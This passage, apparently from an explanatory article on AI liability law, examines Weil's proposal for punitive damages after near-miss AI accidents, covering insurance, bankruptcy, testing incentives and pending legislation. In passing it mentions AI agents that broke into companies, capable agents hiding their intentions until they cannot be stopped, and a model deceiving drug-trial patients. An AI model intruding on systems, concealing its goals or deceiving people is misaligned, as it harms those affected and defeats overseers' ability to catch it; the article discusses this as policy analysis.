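Warnings probably precede some kinds of catastrophe more often than others. AI agents have already broken into several companies without causing a disaster, which is encouraging for Weil's approach because it suggests that badly behaved agents will often reveal themselves while developers can still pay for the damage. But the agents most likely to cause a catastrophe may be those capable enough to hide their intentions until they can no longer be stopped. Weil replies that a slightly different version of such a system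 might well fail early, and that a developer cannot be sure which version it has. He admits that nobody knows how much this helps.

Deliberate misuse may come with fewer warnings. A terrorist who wants to start a pandemic has no reason to practise with a small outbreak. If the first attempt succeeds, there may never be a smaller case to take to court. A failed attack that made a few people ill could be a warning, but only if investigators could trace it to a particular model.

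Compulsory insurance, which Weil also recommends, would not fill this gap. An insurer that had to cover punitive damages would charge very little for that coverage if it also thought a warning accident was unlikely. For such dangers, Weil suggests considering requiring a regulator to approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Trout's fee would also apply whether or not there was an accident.

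### Awards that bankrupt the developer

Punitive damages are supposed to address harms that a developer cannot pay for, but the awards could also be more than it can pay. A developer worth $30 billion could pay less than half of the $80 billion in damages in the extinction example, and the amount it could not pay would not deter it.

Weil's proposal still makes a large difference in such cases. That developer would otherwise face only $400 million in compensation for the drug trial, but punitive damages could take everything it has after an accident that is far more likely than extinction. For a developer of this size, the proposal would work more like a threat to close the company than a precise price for risk.

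The patients could be worse off, though. Suppose each has $2 million in compensatory damages, and the first to reach court are victims of the deception, who each win $602 million in total. About 50 of them would exhaust the $30 billion, and the other 150 patients might receive nothing, even for their medical bills. A statute should require the developer to pay everyone's compensation before any punitive damages. Under that rule, all 200 patients would receive their $2 million, and $29.6 billion would remain.

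Insurance may not be available for the rest. Some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, on the theory that a wrongdoer should bear its own punishment. That theory makes little sense under Weil's proposal, because a developer would owe punitive damages even if it had been careful. A legislature that adopted the proposal would need to change the rule for the compulsory insurance he recommends to cover the largest part of the damages.

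The awards would also be a huge windfall for the patients, so Weil would divert part of them to a fund for AI safety. This would not change what the developer pays after a verdict, but it could reduce what the developer pays in a settlement. Suppose 90% of the $600 million goes to the fund. A patient who won at trial would keep $62 million, while the developer would pay $602 million. If they settled for $300 million instead, the patient would get $238 million more, the developer would pay $302 million less, and the fund would get nothing. A statute could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements too.

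### Reasons not to look for danger

Estimating N requires good evidence about what AI systems might do, and most of that evidence comes from developers. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of punitive damages gives developers another reason not to test their systems or disclose what they find. He considers this especially worrying for AI, since society relies on them to discover risks that nobody else understands.

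Strict liability normally weakens a developer's incentive to avoid testing for risks, but Weil's version of punitive damages would restore it. Suppose a developer's private tests would raise a reasonable estimate of the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000. N would then increase from $80 billion to $800 billion. If the developer never runs the tests, it may persuade a jury to use the lower figure.

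Weil's standard partly answers this because it includes what the developer should have known. A jury could hold the developer to the results of tests that any competent company would have run. But the standard does not help with new tests that only one company has thought of, which may be the most valuable.

The tests also benefit the developer. If they reveal a flaw it can fix cheaply, it can reduce N before release. The developer has the most reason to avoid tests when it expects to find a problem it cannot fix and intends to release the system anyway. Ramakrishnan proposes giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly. Their reports could supply the evidence juries need, so this form of regulation would make Weil's proposal more workable.

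### Progress towards adoption

By early December 2026, no American bill appeared to have adopted Weil's formula. Even the Rhode Island bill he helped design does not charge developers for catastrophes that might have happened. Weil is still promoting the idea. Harvard (2026) advertised a talk in February where he would present it alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the *Oregon Law Review* plans to publish a version of his paper in 2027.

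The ARCH Act does not include Weil's formula either, and Tsalidis could not simply add it to the bill's existing claims. The Act applies only after a catastrophe, while Weil's proposal depends on much smaller accidents. The 100 patients in Weil's drug trial would be too few to meet the Act's threshold of 500 injuries, so there could be no claim under it unless they died. A legislature that wanted both rules would have to let victims of smaller accidents claim without proving fault, at least when the accident suggested that something much worse could have happened.
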